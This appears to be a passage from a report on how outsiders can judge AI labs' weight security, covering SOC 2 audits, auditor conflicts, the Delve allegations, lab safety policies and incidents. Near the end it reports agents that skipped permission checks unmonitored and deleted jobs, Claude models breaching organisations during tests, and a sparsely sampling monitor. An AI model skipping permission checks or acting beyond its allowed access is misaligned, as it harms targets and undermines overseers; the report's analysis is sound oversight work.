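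Goodfire and Stability AI have SOC 3 reports, and Google Cloud lists one. Sensiba points out that Amazon and Microsoft publish their SOC 3 reports but restrict access to their SOC 2 reports. The *OpenAI* page on StackPosture, a site that tracks companies' certificates, lists a public SOC 3 report as of June 2026, but the announcements on OpenAI's portal mention only SOC 2.

A SOC 3 report normally gives outsiders the auditor's name, the dates, the opinion and an outline of the system, which are most of the items in the table above. But it doesn't list the exceptions. Goodfire announced that its audit found none, and anyone who wants to check this must request the full SOC 2 report. A SOC 3 report based on a SOC 2 audit also covers no more than that audit did, so if the audit covered only the service that answers customers, the public summary will too.

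Public scope statements are even easier to provide, but their value depends on careful wording. OpenAI states that an independent auditor has evaluated "the infrastructure supporting" its API and several business versions of ChatGPT. That phrase doesn't make clear whether the audit covered weight storage and training clusters. OpenAI could clarify this by copying a few lines from the system description in its SOC 2 report.

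Registries let anyone check that a certificate is genuine and hasn't expired and, in some cases, see what it covers. This helps catch false or outdated claims, but it doesn't show how the auditor tested the controls.

A redacted SOC 2 report could show much more. The lab would black out the names of people, products and machines, but leave the general subject of each control, the auditor's test and the result. Readers could then see whether the auditor tested 25 cases or 300, how many controls had exceptions, and how often the auditor wrote "No testing performed." Some statutes already let labs redact the safety documents they must publish.

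A lab that publishes a redacted report decides what to black out, and it might choose whatever is most embarrassing. It could reduce this suspicion by giving a reason for each deletion and asking the auditor to confirm that the lab removed only what it described. The auditor would have to agree to this extra work and might not want its name on an edited report.

The accounting profession also has a more ambitious public report, SOC for Cybersecurity. A comparison table in Blanco and Best's statement, on the Department of Labor's website, describes it as suitable for general use and lists analysts and investors among its readers. The accountant gives an opinion on whether the company's controls achieve its security objectives. Management can't carve out its suppliers, because it is responsible for every control in the programme, including those other companies operate.

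This report has no table of tests either, and management can limit it to one part of the business. But a lab could include its research systems and name preventing weight theft as an objective, which would give the public an accountant's opinion on that risk. None of the five labs in the earlier table of certificates lists such a report.

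## How far the auditors can be relied on

An accountant's opinion on a lab's defences is only as reliable as the work behind it. People who can't see the full report can't check that work, so they have to trust the accounting firm, which works for the lab it is judging.

### Who hires the auditor

A lab that wants a SOC 2 report chooses an accounting firm, agrees on a fee and a timetable, and pays the bill. If it dislikes the result, it can hire a different firm next year, so an auditor who records many exceptions risks losing the client. The lab chooses and pays its ISO certifier in the same way. The customers who rely on these documents have no say in who writes them.

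Auditors are also under pressure to do careful work. Accountants in the United States need a state licence, which they can lose. Professional rules forbid them to hold a financial stake in a client or to do its management's job. A well-known firm also has other clients who pay partly for its reputation. But these pressures work only if somebody can discover that an audit was poor. When a company goes bankrupt soon after its auditor approved its accounts, everyone can see that something went wrong. A poor security audit may go unnoticed for years if nobody breaks in or the company never discovers the break-in.

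### Peer review and accreditation

Every three years, another accounting firm reviews each US firm that performs SOC 2 audits, under a programme run by the AICPA. The reviewer studies the firm's quality procedures, reads a sample of its audit files, and gives a rating of pass, pass with deficiencies, or fail. Plante Moran's *Why a high-quality SOC examination report matters* (2026) points out that anyone can look up a firm's status and the date of its latest review in an AICPA database. That helps only if the audited company names its auditor, which OpenAI doesn't do for its SOC 2 report.

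An audit firm under review chooses its own reviewer. AICPA (2026) gives guidance on what to ask candidates and where to find firms that want the work. A separate body must accept the review, which limits how lenient a friendly reviewer can be, but the basic conflict of interest is the same as in the audit.

National accreditation bodies assess ISO certifiers against a standard for certifiers, ISO/IEC 17021-1. A certifier must not design a company's security system and then certify it. Assessors visit the certifier's offices, read its files and watch some of its audits. Watching an audit can reveal problems that aren't recorded in the files, such as an auditor who accepts every answer without asking for evidence. But assessors watch only a few audits, and the certifier pays for its own accreditation. A company can also buy a certificate from an unaccredited firm, and a customer might not notice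 the difference.

### Companies that sell compliance software

Many companies now prepare for audits with software that connects to their cloud accounts and staff records, collects evidence, and shows which controls still lack evidence. The software usually supplies template policies too. The auditor logs in to examine the evidence instead of asking for dozens of screenshots.

Software can improve an audit by checking, for example, whether all 2,000 accounts require a second factor at login, whereas an auditor working by hand might check 25. The auditor still has to confirm that the software found every account and that its results are correct.

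The trouble comes from companies that sell SOC 2 tools. Only accounting firms can sign SOC 2 reports, so some of these sellers send their customers to auditors they know. In February 2026, Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility* described dozens of sellers, some promising results within weeks or even hours. Some had built networks of small accounting firms and alluded in their marketing to thousands of reports a year. An auditor at Schellman said that any five reports from certain firms would be identical apart from the client's logo. Schellman competes with the cheap firms, so it has a commercial reason to complain. The sellers reply that their tools make SOC 2 more efficient and accessible.

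Suppose a software company supplies 80% of an audit firm's clients. Each client pays for its own audit, but the firm's income depends mostly on the software company, which wants its customers to pass quickly. *SOC engagements*, published in the Journal of Accountancy in April, lists contract terms that could threaten the auditor's independence in this position. The terms might let the software company set the audit fee or deadline, sit in on the auditor's conversations with the client, or make the auditor pay to see evidence. The auditor must set the fee, and must turn down the work if no safeguard can remove a serious threat to independence. Promising customers a "100% pass rate" may also break the profession's advertising rules.

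### The accusations against Delve

Delve, a compliance-software company founded in 2023, reached a valuation of $300 million. In March 2026 DeepDelver, an anonymous writer who claimed to work for a former customer, alleged in *Delve* that the company had committed fraud by inventing evidence, writing the auditors' conclusions itself, and using audit firms that signed without checking.

According to DeepDelver's account of buying the service, Delve first asked for $15,000 and eventually accepted $6,000 for SOC 2, with an ISO 27001 certificate and a 200-hour penetration test included. Even if both audits had cost nothing, that would have paid the testers only $30 an hour. DeepDelver says the test never took place, and that Delve offered ready-made minutes of board meetings that had never happened. By this account, the customer was partly at fault, because it adopted policies it knew were inaccurate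 rather than spend a week correcting them, and kept quiet when its own customers received false answers about its security.

The main evidence is a collection of draft reports that leaked from Delve in December 2025. DeepDelver counted 494 SOC 2 drafts and found the same sentence about security software in 493 of them. This shows that Delve used a template, but it doesn't prove that nobody did the audits. METR's and QuesTek's reports, both from the same audit firm, also share a passage.

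The test results are harder to explain. According to DeepDelver, all 259 Type 2 drafts stated that the company had made no significant changes to its key staff during the audit period. Even if 99% of companies had made none, the chance that all 259 had made none would be only about 7%. If 90% had made none, the chance would be practically zero. The drafts also all reported no security incidents, in a sentence with the same word missing each time.

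But these were drafts, and an auditor could have received one with the results already filled in, carried out the tests, and corrected whatever was wrong. That would be bad practice, because the auditor might be tempted to leave the text unchanged, but it wouldn't be a fake audit. The final reports and the auditors' working files would show whether the auditors did the tests and made corrections.

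Normally only the audit firm and the software company could have made this comparison. A customer sees one report at a time, under a promise of confidentiality, and each of the 259 drafts might look reasonable by itself.

### What Delve answered

Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* denied that the company conducts audits or issues reports. Delve said that it gathers evidence and provides a draft, and that independent, licensed auditors then test the controls and issue the final report. It also said that customers can bring their own auditor, that companies using the same standards naturally end up with similar reports, and that the board minutes were templates for customers to edit.

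This is a fair explanation of the shared sentences and lists of controls. It doesn't explain why a draft would already contain test results, unless they were placeholders, and Delve didn't say they were.

A later statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, was more apologetic. In it, Kaushik, the chief executive, wrote that the company had grown quickly and fallen short of its own standards. Delve was removing some audit firms from its network, offering every active customer a free new audit and penetration test, and stopping any automation that touched the auditors' work. Kaushik still rejected the accusations and said that an attacker had bought the service under false pretences to steal the documents. That may be true, but it doesn't affect whether the documents are genuine.

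Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed Delve, removed it from its directory, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). Delve's co-founder described this as "parting ways". In May, Fortune's *Greenboard raises $15.5 million Series A to keep compliance from slowing down* (2026) still called the claims against Delve allegations.

### What its customers did

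Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* names Wispr Flow, Lovable and 11x among the customers that announced a move to rival platforms. Another customer, Scape, expressed confidence in its security and noted that its audit firm, Accorp Partners, had been through the AICPA's peer-review programme (Scape's *Our response to the Delve compliance report*). Scape also sought a new independent review. DeepDelver accuses Accorp, among other firms, of signing reports without proper checks. Whether or not the accusation is true, outsiders could look up Accorp's peer-review status but not its work for Scape.

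LiteLLM's case is the best known because attackers struck during the same week. LiteLLM makes software that lets developers use more than 100 AI models through one interface. On 24 March, attackers published two malicious versions of the software that stole passwords and cloud keys from the computers that installed them. The malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes, according to the trade publication TechInformed. One victim was Mercor, which provides training data and works with OpenAI and Anthropic (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*).

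TechInformed cites a TechCrunch report that Delve had handled LiteLLM's earlier certification. The known facts don't show that a bad audit led to the break-in. The attackers got in through Trivy, a compromised security scanner that LiteLLM used when building its software. LiteLLM also blamed its own practices, such as storing long-lived release passwords where the scanner could reach them and not pinning the scanner to a specific version. A careful auditor might have questioned these practices, but the SOC 2 criteria don't specifically forbid them. One of the lawsuits over the Mercor breach names Delve and LiteLLM's maker as defendants alongside Mercor, according to ComplianceHub's *Five Lawsuits Mercor Data Breach Litigation Breakdown*, so a court may have to consider whether a bad audit led to the break-in.

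On 30 March, LiteLLM announced that it would repeat its SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001 audits using Vanta, one of Delve's competitors, and look for independent auditors. It has since completed the SOC 2 audit. Its notice, *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available*, says that an independent auditor validated the work but doesn't name the firm. People with access to the report can presumably find the name there, but everyone else knows only that LiteLLM changed its software supplier and that an unnamed auditor was satisfied.

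No lab in the earlier table of certificates is known to have used Delve. A large lab can afford an established auditor, and its biggest customers probably read the report more closely than a start-up's customers do. But a lab's suppliers may be much smaller, and if the lab accepts their SOC 2 reports without reading them, it is relying on auditors it knows nothing about.

### How the AICPA changed its reviews

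The AICPA's magazine had warned about rushed reports before DeepDelver's article appeared. The AICPA's *Reviewer Alert* for peer reviewers (May 2026) treats the hours an auditor spends on a SOC 2 engagement as a risk factor. It also says reviewers should ask which software the firm uses and whether its timetable is realistic.

If something looks wrong, peer reviewers should compare several SOC 2 files, often about five, from different partners in an audit firm. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* explains that identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests can show that the firm didn't tailor its audits to its clients. The reviewer would class those audits as "nonconforming", meaning they broke professional standards in some important way. The firm might have to change its procedures or let an outsider check its finished audits.

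Comparing files is an improvement, since a template is almost invisible in a single file. If half of a firm's reports came from one template, five files chosen at random would include at least two of them about 81% of the time. If only a fifth of them did, the figure would be 26%. These numbers are a rough guide, because reviewers don't pick files entirely at random. Clients also have to wait for the next review, which could be nearly three years away.

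None of this changes who pays the auditor. Some people want to go further and create a body to audit the auditors. The best evidence on whether different incentives would help comes from factories in India.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

Some factories in the Indian state of Gujarat must hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Like an AI lab, each factory traditionally chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement for two years (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

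Researchers randomly chose about half of 473 factories for a new audit system. Auditors were assigned to these factories at random and paid from a common pool, with a fixed fee high enough to cover proper measurements. Engineers went back to some of the factories to repeat the readings. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy. The other factories hired auditors in the usual way.

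Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust). Independent measurements put the true figure at 59%. This means that of every 93 factories the auditors passed, at least 52 exceeded the limit, so more than half of the clean reports were wrong.

Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report a factory as compliant when it wasn't. Some auditing firms worked under both systems and reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that the incentives made the difference. The factories also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because the worst polluters improved.

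This is strong evidence that auditors who depend on their clients can report falsely on a large scale, and that changing their incentives can prevent much of this. We can't infer that 59% of labs with clean SOC 2 reports have broken controls, because Gujarat's auditors were small local firms competing on price, and the big accounting firms have more to lose from a scandal. The cheap end of the SOC 2 market, though, looks uncomfortably similar to Gujarat's.

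Repeat checks would work better for some parts of a lab audit than for others. A second auditor could recount the missing signatures on a list of access approvals, much as an engineer can measure the same chimney again and compare the two numbers, but two honest auditors might disagree about whether a control's design is good enough. Random assignment would be harder for labs because few firms understand training clusters, and a lab would have to trust its secrets to whichever one it was assigned. The experiment also combined several changes, so it can't show how much each contributed. If labs could adopt only one change, repeat checks would probably be the easiest, since the lab could keep its auditor.

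Gujarat also had a legal limit on pollution and a regulator who could punish factories that broke it. Honest SOC 2 auditors would report more accurately on the controls a lab had chosen, but they wouldn't make the lab include its weights in the audit.

### Websites with a trust seal

Weak certification can also attract the wrong applicants. In the 2000s, many websites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, a company that certified their privacy practices. Benjamin Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results* (2011) compared sites that had the seal with other popular sites. It used data from SiteAdvisor, a service whose software visited websites, downloaded their programs and signed up with new email addresses to see how much spam arrived.

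SiteAdvisor marked 5.4% of the sites with the seal as untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of those without it. Visitors would have done better to treat the seal as a slight warning, although most sites that had it were fine.

Edelman's explanation is that TRUSTe checked too little. A seal helps a dubious site a lot but adds almost nothing for a famous shop that people already trust, so dubious sites will apply if the check is easy to pass. BBBOnline, a rival seal with somewhat stricter requirements, seemed to have some positive value.

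SOC 2 reports probably don't attract dishonest companies in the same way. They cost more than a seal, and business customers demand them from good and bad suppliers alike. Edelman's comparison also wasn't an experiment, so sites with the seal may have differed from the rest in other ways. The gap remained, though, when Edelman looked only at complex commercial sites.

The study measured trustworthiness with SiteAdvisor, which looked for harmful downloads and spam. TRUSTe looked mainly at whether a site followed its stated privacy policy, so a site could keep every promise in its policy and still install harmful software on a visitor's computer. Similarly, a lab can keep all its promises to customers while guarding its weights badly.

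### Whether certified companies suffer fewer breaches

Nobody has published the most useful kind of study, which would give SOC 2 or ISO 27001 audits to some companies at random and compare their break-ins over the following years with those at companies that weren't audited. Researchers have looked more at the financial effects of ISO 27001. Hsu and colleagues (2016) found no significant improvement in the performance of certified companies, but Podrecca and colleagues (2022) found gains in profitability and productivity. Neither result shows whether certification prevented break-ins.

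Certifiers' own figures are weak evidence that certification prevents breaches. HITRUST, which certifies many American healthcare companies, reported breaches in 0.59% of its certified systems in 2024. Without a comparison group of similar uncertified systems, it's impossible to tell how much the certificate helped.

The evidence is more promising for Cyber Essentials, a certificate backed by the British government for basic safeguards such as prompt software updates. The government reports that organisations with those safeguards make 92% fewer cyber insurance claims. Careful organisations are more likely to apply for the certificate, so it can't account for the whole difference. Still, the result fits RAND's examples of criminals who got in through flaws that victims could have fixed years earlier.

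A convincing study of whether certification prevents breaches would need thousands of companies. Suppose 5% of uncertified companies and 4% of certified ones suffer a serious breach each year, so that certification prevents one breach in five. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 6,700 companies in each group. They would also have to account for breaches that companies hide or never notice. Better-run companies may notice more of their breaches, which would make certification look less effective than it is.

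Only a few labs develop the most capable models, and RAND counted one or perhaps two leaks of such a model's weights. So no statistical study of labs could show whether a certificate prevents these leaks.

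## What outsiders can infer from public evidence

Outsiders who can't read a lab's audit reports can still read its safety policy, look up its score in published rankings, follow news of its accidents and scan its public servers, all without having to trust an auditor. But most of this evidence covers only part of the path an attacker would take to the weights, and some of it reflects how much a lab publishes more than how good its security is.

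### What the labs promise

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a policy on how protection should increase as models become more dangerous. Outsiders can use these policies to learn what protection each lab thinks it needs, and can compare them with later versions, but they can't use them to confirm that a lab has installed a particular safeguard.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could help people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises to "maintain or improve on" its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. ASL-3 is Anthropic's own standard, which it activated in May 2025, and is different from RAND's SL3.

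Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to design new weapons. It recommends stronger security for the industry as a whole, roughly in line with RAND's SL4, which is meant to stop ordinary state operations. It makes the same recommendation for models that could automate AI research, but itself promises only to fund ambitious security research and to log all critical development work, using AI to search the logs for threats.

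Anthropic says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally, because a developer that stopped to add protections might let the least careful developers set the pace. This is a reasonable argument against pausing development, but a weaker one for leaving weights where a state could steal them, at least when a lab's model is better than anything else a thief could get. If a rival's model were just as good and just as easy to steal, better protection at one lab would mostly lead the thief to steal from the other.

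Small changes in wording can matter as much as the main commitments. According to Anthropic's list of revisions, on 14 May 2025 it amended a footnote about which insiders its ASL-3 security standard covers. The footnote had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but the new version excluded all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a state had recruited them. Anthropic called the revision minor and activated the standard later that month. A critic could suspect the company of weakening the standard just before it had to meet it, but Anthropic may have been correcting a commitment it never meant to make.

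The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lists the kinds of safeguard that a model with "High" capability needs, such as access management, several layers of defence and checks on suppliers, but it doesn't use RAND's levels. OpenAI also promises to have outside auditors test its controls regularly and to publish summaries of the findings. Outsiders can check whether it publishes those summaries, and a list of certificates wouldn't be enough to keep the promise.

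Google DeepMind ties its *Frontier Safety Framework* to RAND's scale. The September 2025 version recommends roughly SL2 for models that could substantially help someone build weapons of mass destruction, SL3 for models that greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. Using a public scale makes the policy easy to evaluate and criticise. RAND doesn't expect SL2 to stop organised crime, let alone a state, so SL2 seems low for a model that could help build a biological weapon.

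| Lab | Version | What the policy contains on security | Use of RAND's levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 2026 | A promise to keep or improve its ASL-3 protections | SL4, as a recommendation to the industry |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | A list of safeguards for "High" capability, with outside audits | None |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | Recommended levels that rise with a model's capabilities | SL2 to SL4 |

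A promise is easiest to check if it has a date and a test. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes one such promise. In February 2026 the company gave itself until January 2027 to become at least as good at finding "jailbreaks", ways round a model's safeguards, as all the participants in its bug-bounty programme together. It declared the goal met in October, after comparing its automated system with bounties that had run from April to September. Anthropic judged the result itself, and the goal had nothing to do with theft, but a lab could set a security goal in the same form. For example, it could promise that by a certain date no more than 20 people would be able to copy its weights.

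### What Anthropic concedes in its risk report

Anthropic also publishes reports on the dangers its models pose. The February 2026 report has about two pages on model-weight security, and the *Risk Report* (2026) from August also has an appendix on the subject.

ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a security blog, summarises the ten controls in that appendix. They include the second approval, the physical login keys and the limit on outgoing data that Anthropic described in May 2025. Staff also have to use authorised devices, privileged cloud accounts have to prove their identity again every hour, and machines run only approved programs. Anthropic divides its network into segments and restricts where cloud storage may be. It also rejects privileged operations from unapproved places and watches centrally for unusual activity.

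This is far more specific than a certificate, and an outsider can recognise several of RAND's measures in it. But it isn't enough to place Anthropic on RAND's scale, because a placement often depends on a number, such as how many people can copy the weights.

Anthropic also attached caveats to six of the ten controls, but redacted the caveats and didn't identify which six controls they apply to. If the caveats were distributed at random, the chance that none applied to the three controls an outsider cares most about, such as the limit on outgoing data, the second approval and the network segments, would be 4/10 × 3/9 × 2/8, or about 3%. A caveat may be trivial, for example that a control doesn't yet apply to a system Anthropic is about to retire, or it could describe a serious security gap. Readers at least know that these caveats exist, whereas they can't tell whether a SOC 2 report lists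 any exceptions if they don't have access to it.

Anthropic designed its ASL-3 protections to stop criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that use chains of "zero-day" flaws, which the software's makers don't yet know about. According to Faisal, Anthropic wrote that its security was not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. It added that no frontier developer, itself included, meets that standard, and that it was investing heavily to do so.

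"Out of scope" means that Anthropic doesn't claim its protections would stop these attackers. The company may still take them into account, and some of the ten controls would also hinder spies. But a customer who had seen only Anthropic's certificates would probably not have guessed that the company considered its own protection inadequate.

A lab's admission that it couldn't stop a determined state is better evidence than a claim that its security is excellent, because a well-protected lab has little reason to make such an admission. Suppose that 20% of labs could stop a determined state, and that 95% of those labs and 80% of the others would call their security excellent. The claim would then raise the chance that a lab could stop a state only from 20% to about 23%. Suppose also that 2% of the strong labs and 30% of the weak ones would publicly admit that they couldn't. The admission would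 lower the chance from 20% to under 2%. These percentages are invented, but the admission would remain the stronger evidence under most reasonable changes to them.

Parts of the passage also serve Anthropic's interests. Anthropic writes that no other developer meets the bar either, which makes its own position look normal. It presumably can't see inside its rivals' networks, so this claim deserves about as much trust as any company's opinion of its competitors. Anthropic also argues for industry-wide security rules, and admitting that labs can't yet stop state attackers supports its case.

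Anthropic expects its model weights to become harder to protect. It keeps adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies, which creates more places to attack. It also thinks models are improving faster than defences, which helps attackers. As the company makes its models harder to misuse or imitate through the ordinary service, stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive, so a lab that improves its other safeguards could increase the incentive to steal them.

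thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long commentary, objects that ASL-3 is no longer enough. Anthropic disclosed an internal model, "Model 2", that is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, its strongest model outside the company. It plans to use Model 2 only internally. A certificate for Anthropic's commercial products might therefore have no bearing on the weights that a state would most like to steal.

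The report also gives a rare account of a failure inside a research cluster. An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents that skipped permission checks, and nobody was monitoring any of them. Anthropic found out when one agent deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic believes the agent made an honest mistake but can't confirm this because it has no record of what the agent did.

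Outsiders can conclude from this that some activity on Anthropic's most sensitive machines went unrecorded in mid-2026, but not that the agents could have copied the weights. An intruder who quietly read files would have been harder to notice than an agent that deleted other people's work, unless the transfer set off another alarm. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the agents, but its automated monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters.

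Anthropic chose which failures to include in its Risk Report. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* says the company asked a Claude model to review part of the report and then published the model's criticisms. One was that Anthropic had completely blacked out an incident that was among the most informative about how its models behave. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, METR, 2026) covers the same part of the report, not the security appendix.

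### What a zero on a scorecard means

Sixteen companies made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024, including one to protect unreleased model weights. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) searched for public evidence that the companies had kept these commitments. For weight security, they looked for documented cybersecurity practices, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. Two researchers scored each company separately, using documents published by the end of 2024, and the whole team settled disagreements.

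Companies scored 17% on average for weight security, the lowest figure for any of the eight commitments. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each got two points out of three, Amazon and Google got one, and the other eleven got none. That makes eight points out of a possible 48. (The paper also gives the average as 22.9% in one place, but this would take eleven points, and five companies with at most two points each can't reach eleven.)

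A zero means the researchers found no public document that satisfied them. A company may have excellent security and say nothing about it, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it might stay silent for security reasons. They also point out that some of the companies hardly develop models. Meta, which scored zero, was giving away the weights of its leading models at the time, so it had less to protect from theft.

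Earning a point is also weak evidence of security. OpenAI and Microsoft earned theirs partly by stating that they had a secure research environment and controlled access to it, and the researchers could not test either statement. A company could raise its score from zero to 33% by publishing a convincing page about its insider-threat programme, without changing anything on its network.

The study is much better evidence of what companies disclose than of how secure they are. At least one company had published something on each of the three subjects, apparently without thinking it would help a thief, so the others can't easily argue that they can't even say whether they have an insider-threat programme. The scores are nearly two years old, and Anthropic has published much more since.

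Overall ratings are even less useful for judging weight security. Meta scored 67% across all the White House commitments despite its zero on weight security, because only three of the 30 questions were about it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asks a panel of experts to grade companies in six areas for its *AI Safety Index*, but none of those areas is security. Anthropic and OpenAI got the best overall grade in the December 2025 edition, a C+. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates how well companies manage risk in general, and in 2025 it gave Anthropic 35% and OpenAI 33%.

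The *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which began at Stanford, measures openness with 100 questions on topics including training data, computing power and how people use a model. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, which means outsiders have less information to work with. But a lab can lose points for not describing its training data, which doesn't affect whether somebody could steal its model.

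### What accidents and conduct reveal

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into Hugging Face's computers. Anthropic then searched its own records and disclosed three similar cases the same month. *Anthropic confirms its AI breached 3 organizations during testing* (Kelley, 2026) reports that three Claude models accidentally had internet access during security tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), somebody had misconfigured a test environment that another company provided. Anthropic had switched off the models' usual safeguards against hacking for the tests.

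In August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported a separate case in which it had deliberately given models internet access, and ten of its 122 test runs led to actions against real targets. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and an OpenAI model took the other two. The institute ran the test itself, so the result is evidence about the models and not about either lab's defences.

None of these models took its own weights with it. In such a test, the weights normally stay on the machines that run the model, while the model sends commands to a separate computer. Anthropic also judged that its models had stayed within a narrow scope and were still trying to solve the exercises they had been given. So although the incidents show that Anthropic was relying on a barrier that didn't exist, they don't show that anyone could have copied the weights.

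The delay in detection is more worrying. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, wrote to Anthropic that, by the company's own account, the first incident happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. A thief with a fast connection might need only a few hours to copy a model's weights. Anthropic probably monitors its weight storage much more closely than its test records, but outsiders have no example of the alarms on that storage working.

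Checking only a small share of traffic can explain such delays. According to ai.rud.is, the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating occurred in a type of traffic that an automated monitor sampled at a rate of only 0.2%. If a monitor picks requests independently at that rate, it has about an 18% chance of checking at least one request from an incident that involves 100.

In another case from April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get a key to several models, including Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public. They had access for roughly two weeks before Anthropic learned about it and cut them off within 90 minutes. They could use the models but never reached the weights. The case suggests that Anthropic responds quickly once it knows about a problem but can take much longer to discover one.

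In September 2026, three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, used Claude to break into OpenAI (CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026)). They did it as part of a bug-hunting programme (Rao's *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (2026)). The success of such a small team reflects badly on OpenAI's defences, but it is a good sign that the company invites people to try, since a lab that forbids outside testing will have fewer embarrassing stories and may have more flaws. Getting into some part of OpenAI also falls far short of copying its weights.

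Some breaches become public long after they happen. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and took details of the company's technology from employees' discussions. OpenAI told its staff in April 2023 but did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken no customer data. An outsider counting OpenAI's publicly known breaches would have missed this one for more than a year.

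A count of reported incidents can rank labs in the wrong order. Suppose Lab A suffers four intrusions, notices three and reports all three, while Lab B suffers ten and reports one. Lab A looks three times as bad, although Lab B had more than twice as many intrusions.

The lack of publicly known weight thefts is weak evidence of good security. Suppose five labs each went three years without a publicly known theft, or 15 lab-years in total. Even if every theft became public, this record couldn't rule out, with 95% confidence, an 18% chance of theft per lab per year (1 − 0.05^(1/15) ≈ 0.18). If only one theft in five became public, it couldn't rule out a 90% chance. Few people would believe the true rate is that high, but their reasons have to come from something other than the record, such as how hard the theft would be or how stolen models would probably show up in use.

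Outsiders can also learn from what labs do after an accident, particularly if the labs give something up. International Business Times' *Anthropic Spotted Unauthorized Actions By Agents* (2026) reports that Anthropic paused some training and evaluations, and that OpenAI had paused work in August because of possible critical cybersecurity risks. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay.

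Six weeks without a big training run sets back a company in a race, so Anthropic's management probably believes the security work matters. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic found a serious weakness or simply has higher standards than its rivals. They also don't know how much of the time will go to protecting weights rather than to alignment, the work of making models behave as intended. They could infer more from the delay if Anthropic published in January what it had changed.

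### What a scan can see from outside

Anyone can examine the part of a company's network that can be reached from the internet. Scanning software connects to the company's public addresses, records which programs respond, and checks for known flaws and insecure settings. Insurers and large customers buy ratings based on these scans because the scans don't require the company's cooperation.

The best-known evidence that outside measurements can predict security incidents dates from 2015. For *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach*, Yang Liu and colleagues collected 258 measurements of each organisation's network. Some were signs of poor management, such as misconfigured servers. Others were signs that criminals already controlled some of its machines, such as spam coming from its addresses. The researchers trained a program on some of these organisations and tested it on others, using more than 1,000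 reported incidents from 2013 and 2014. It correctly flagged 90% of the organisations that had an incident and wrongly flagged 10% of those that didn't.

A flag from the program would be weaker evidence than these figures suggest. If 50 out of 1,000 organisations have an incident in a year, the program would flag 45 of them, along with 95 of the other 950. Only 45 of the 140 flagged organisations, or 32%, would have an incident. An insurer could still use the flags to charge all 140 a higher premium, but they are less useful for judging one particular lab.

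The forecasts also concerned ordinary incidents, such as hacked websites, at organisations that mostly ran their own servers. A lab today may serve customers from a cloud company's addresses, behind software that filters all traffic, so the scan may measure the cloud company's diligence more than the lab's.

A research cluster doesn't normally have public addresses. Researchers reach it through a login system, and the machines that hold the weights don't respond to connections from outside, so a scan of the most isolated system would find nothing. A scan also can't show whether 20 people or 2,000 can copy the weights, and it can't detect a bribed employee, a missing second approval or a forgotten copy on an internal server.

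Outsiders can learn a lot from a security failure that becomes public. In January 2025, researchers at Wiz, a cloud-security company, found a database belonging to DeepSeek, the Chinese AI developer, that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It contained chat histories and secret keys. DeepSeek closed it after Wiz reported it. An outsider could reasonably conclude that DeepSeek's basic checks had failed, even without knowing how it stored its weights. If Wiz had found nothing, outsiders could not have drawn an equally strong conclusion about DeepSeek's security.

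### The reviews that put two labs near SL3

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to state hackers. Two unnamed sources put both companies at or just below SL3 on RAND's scale, the level meant to stop organised crime and insiders. According to Faisal, Anthropic replied that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. Reuters could not verify the story.

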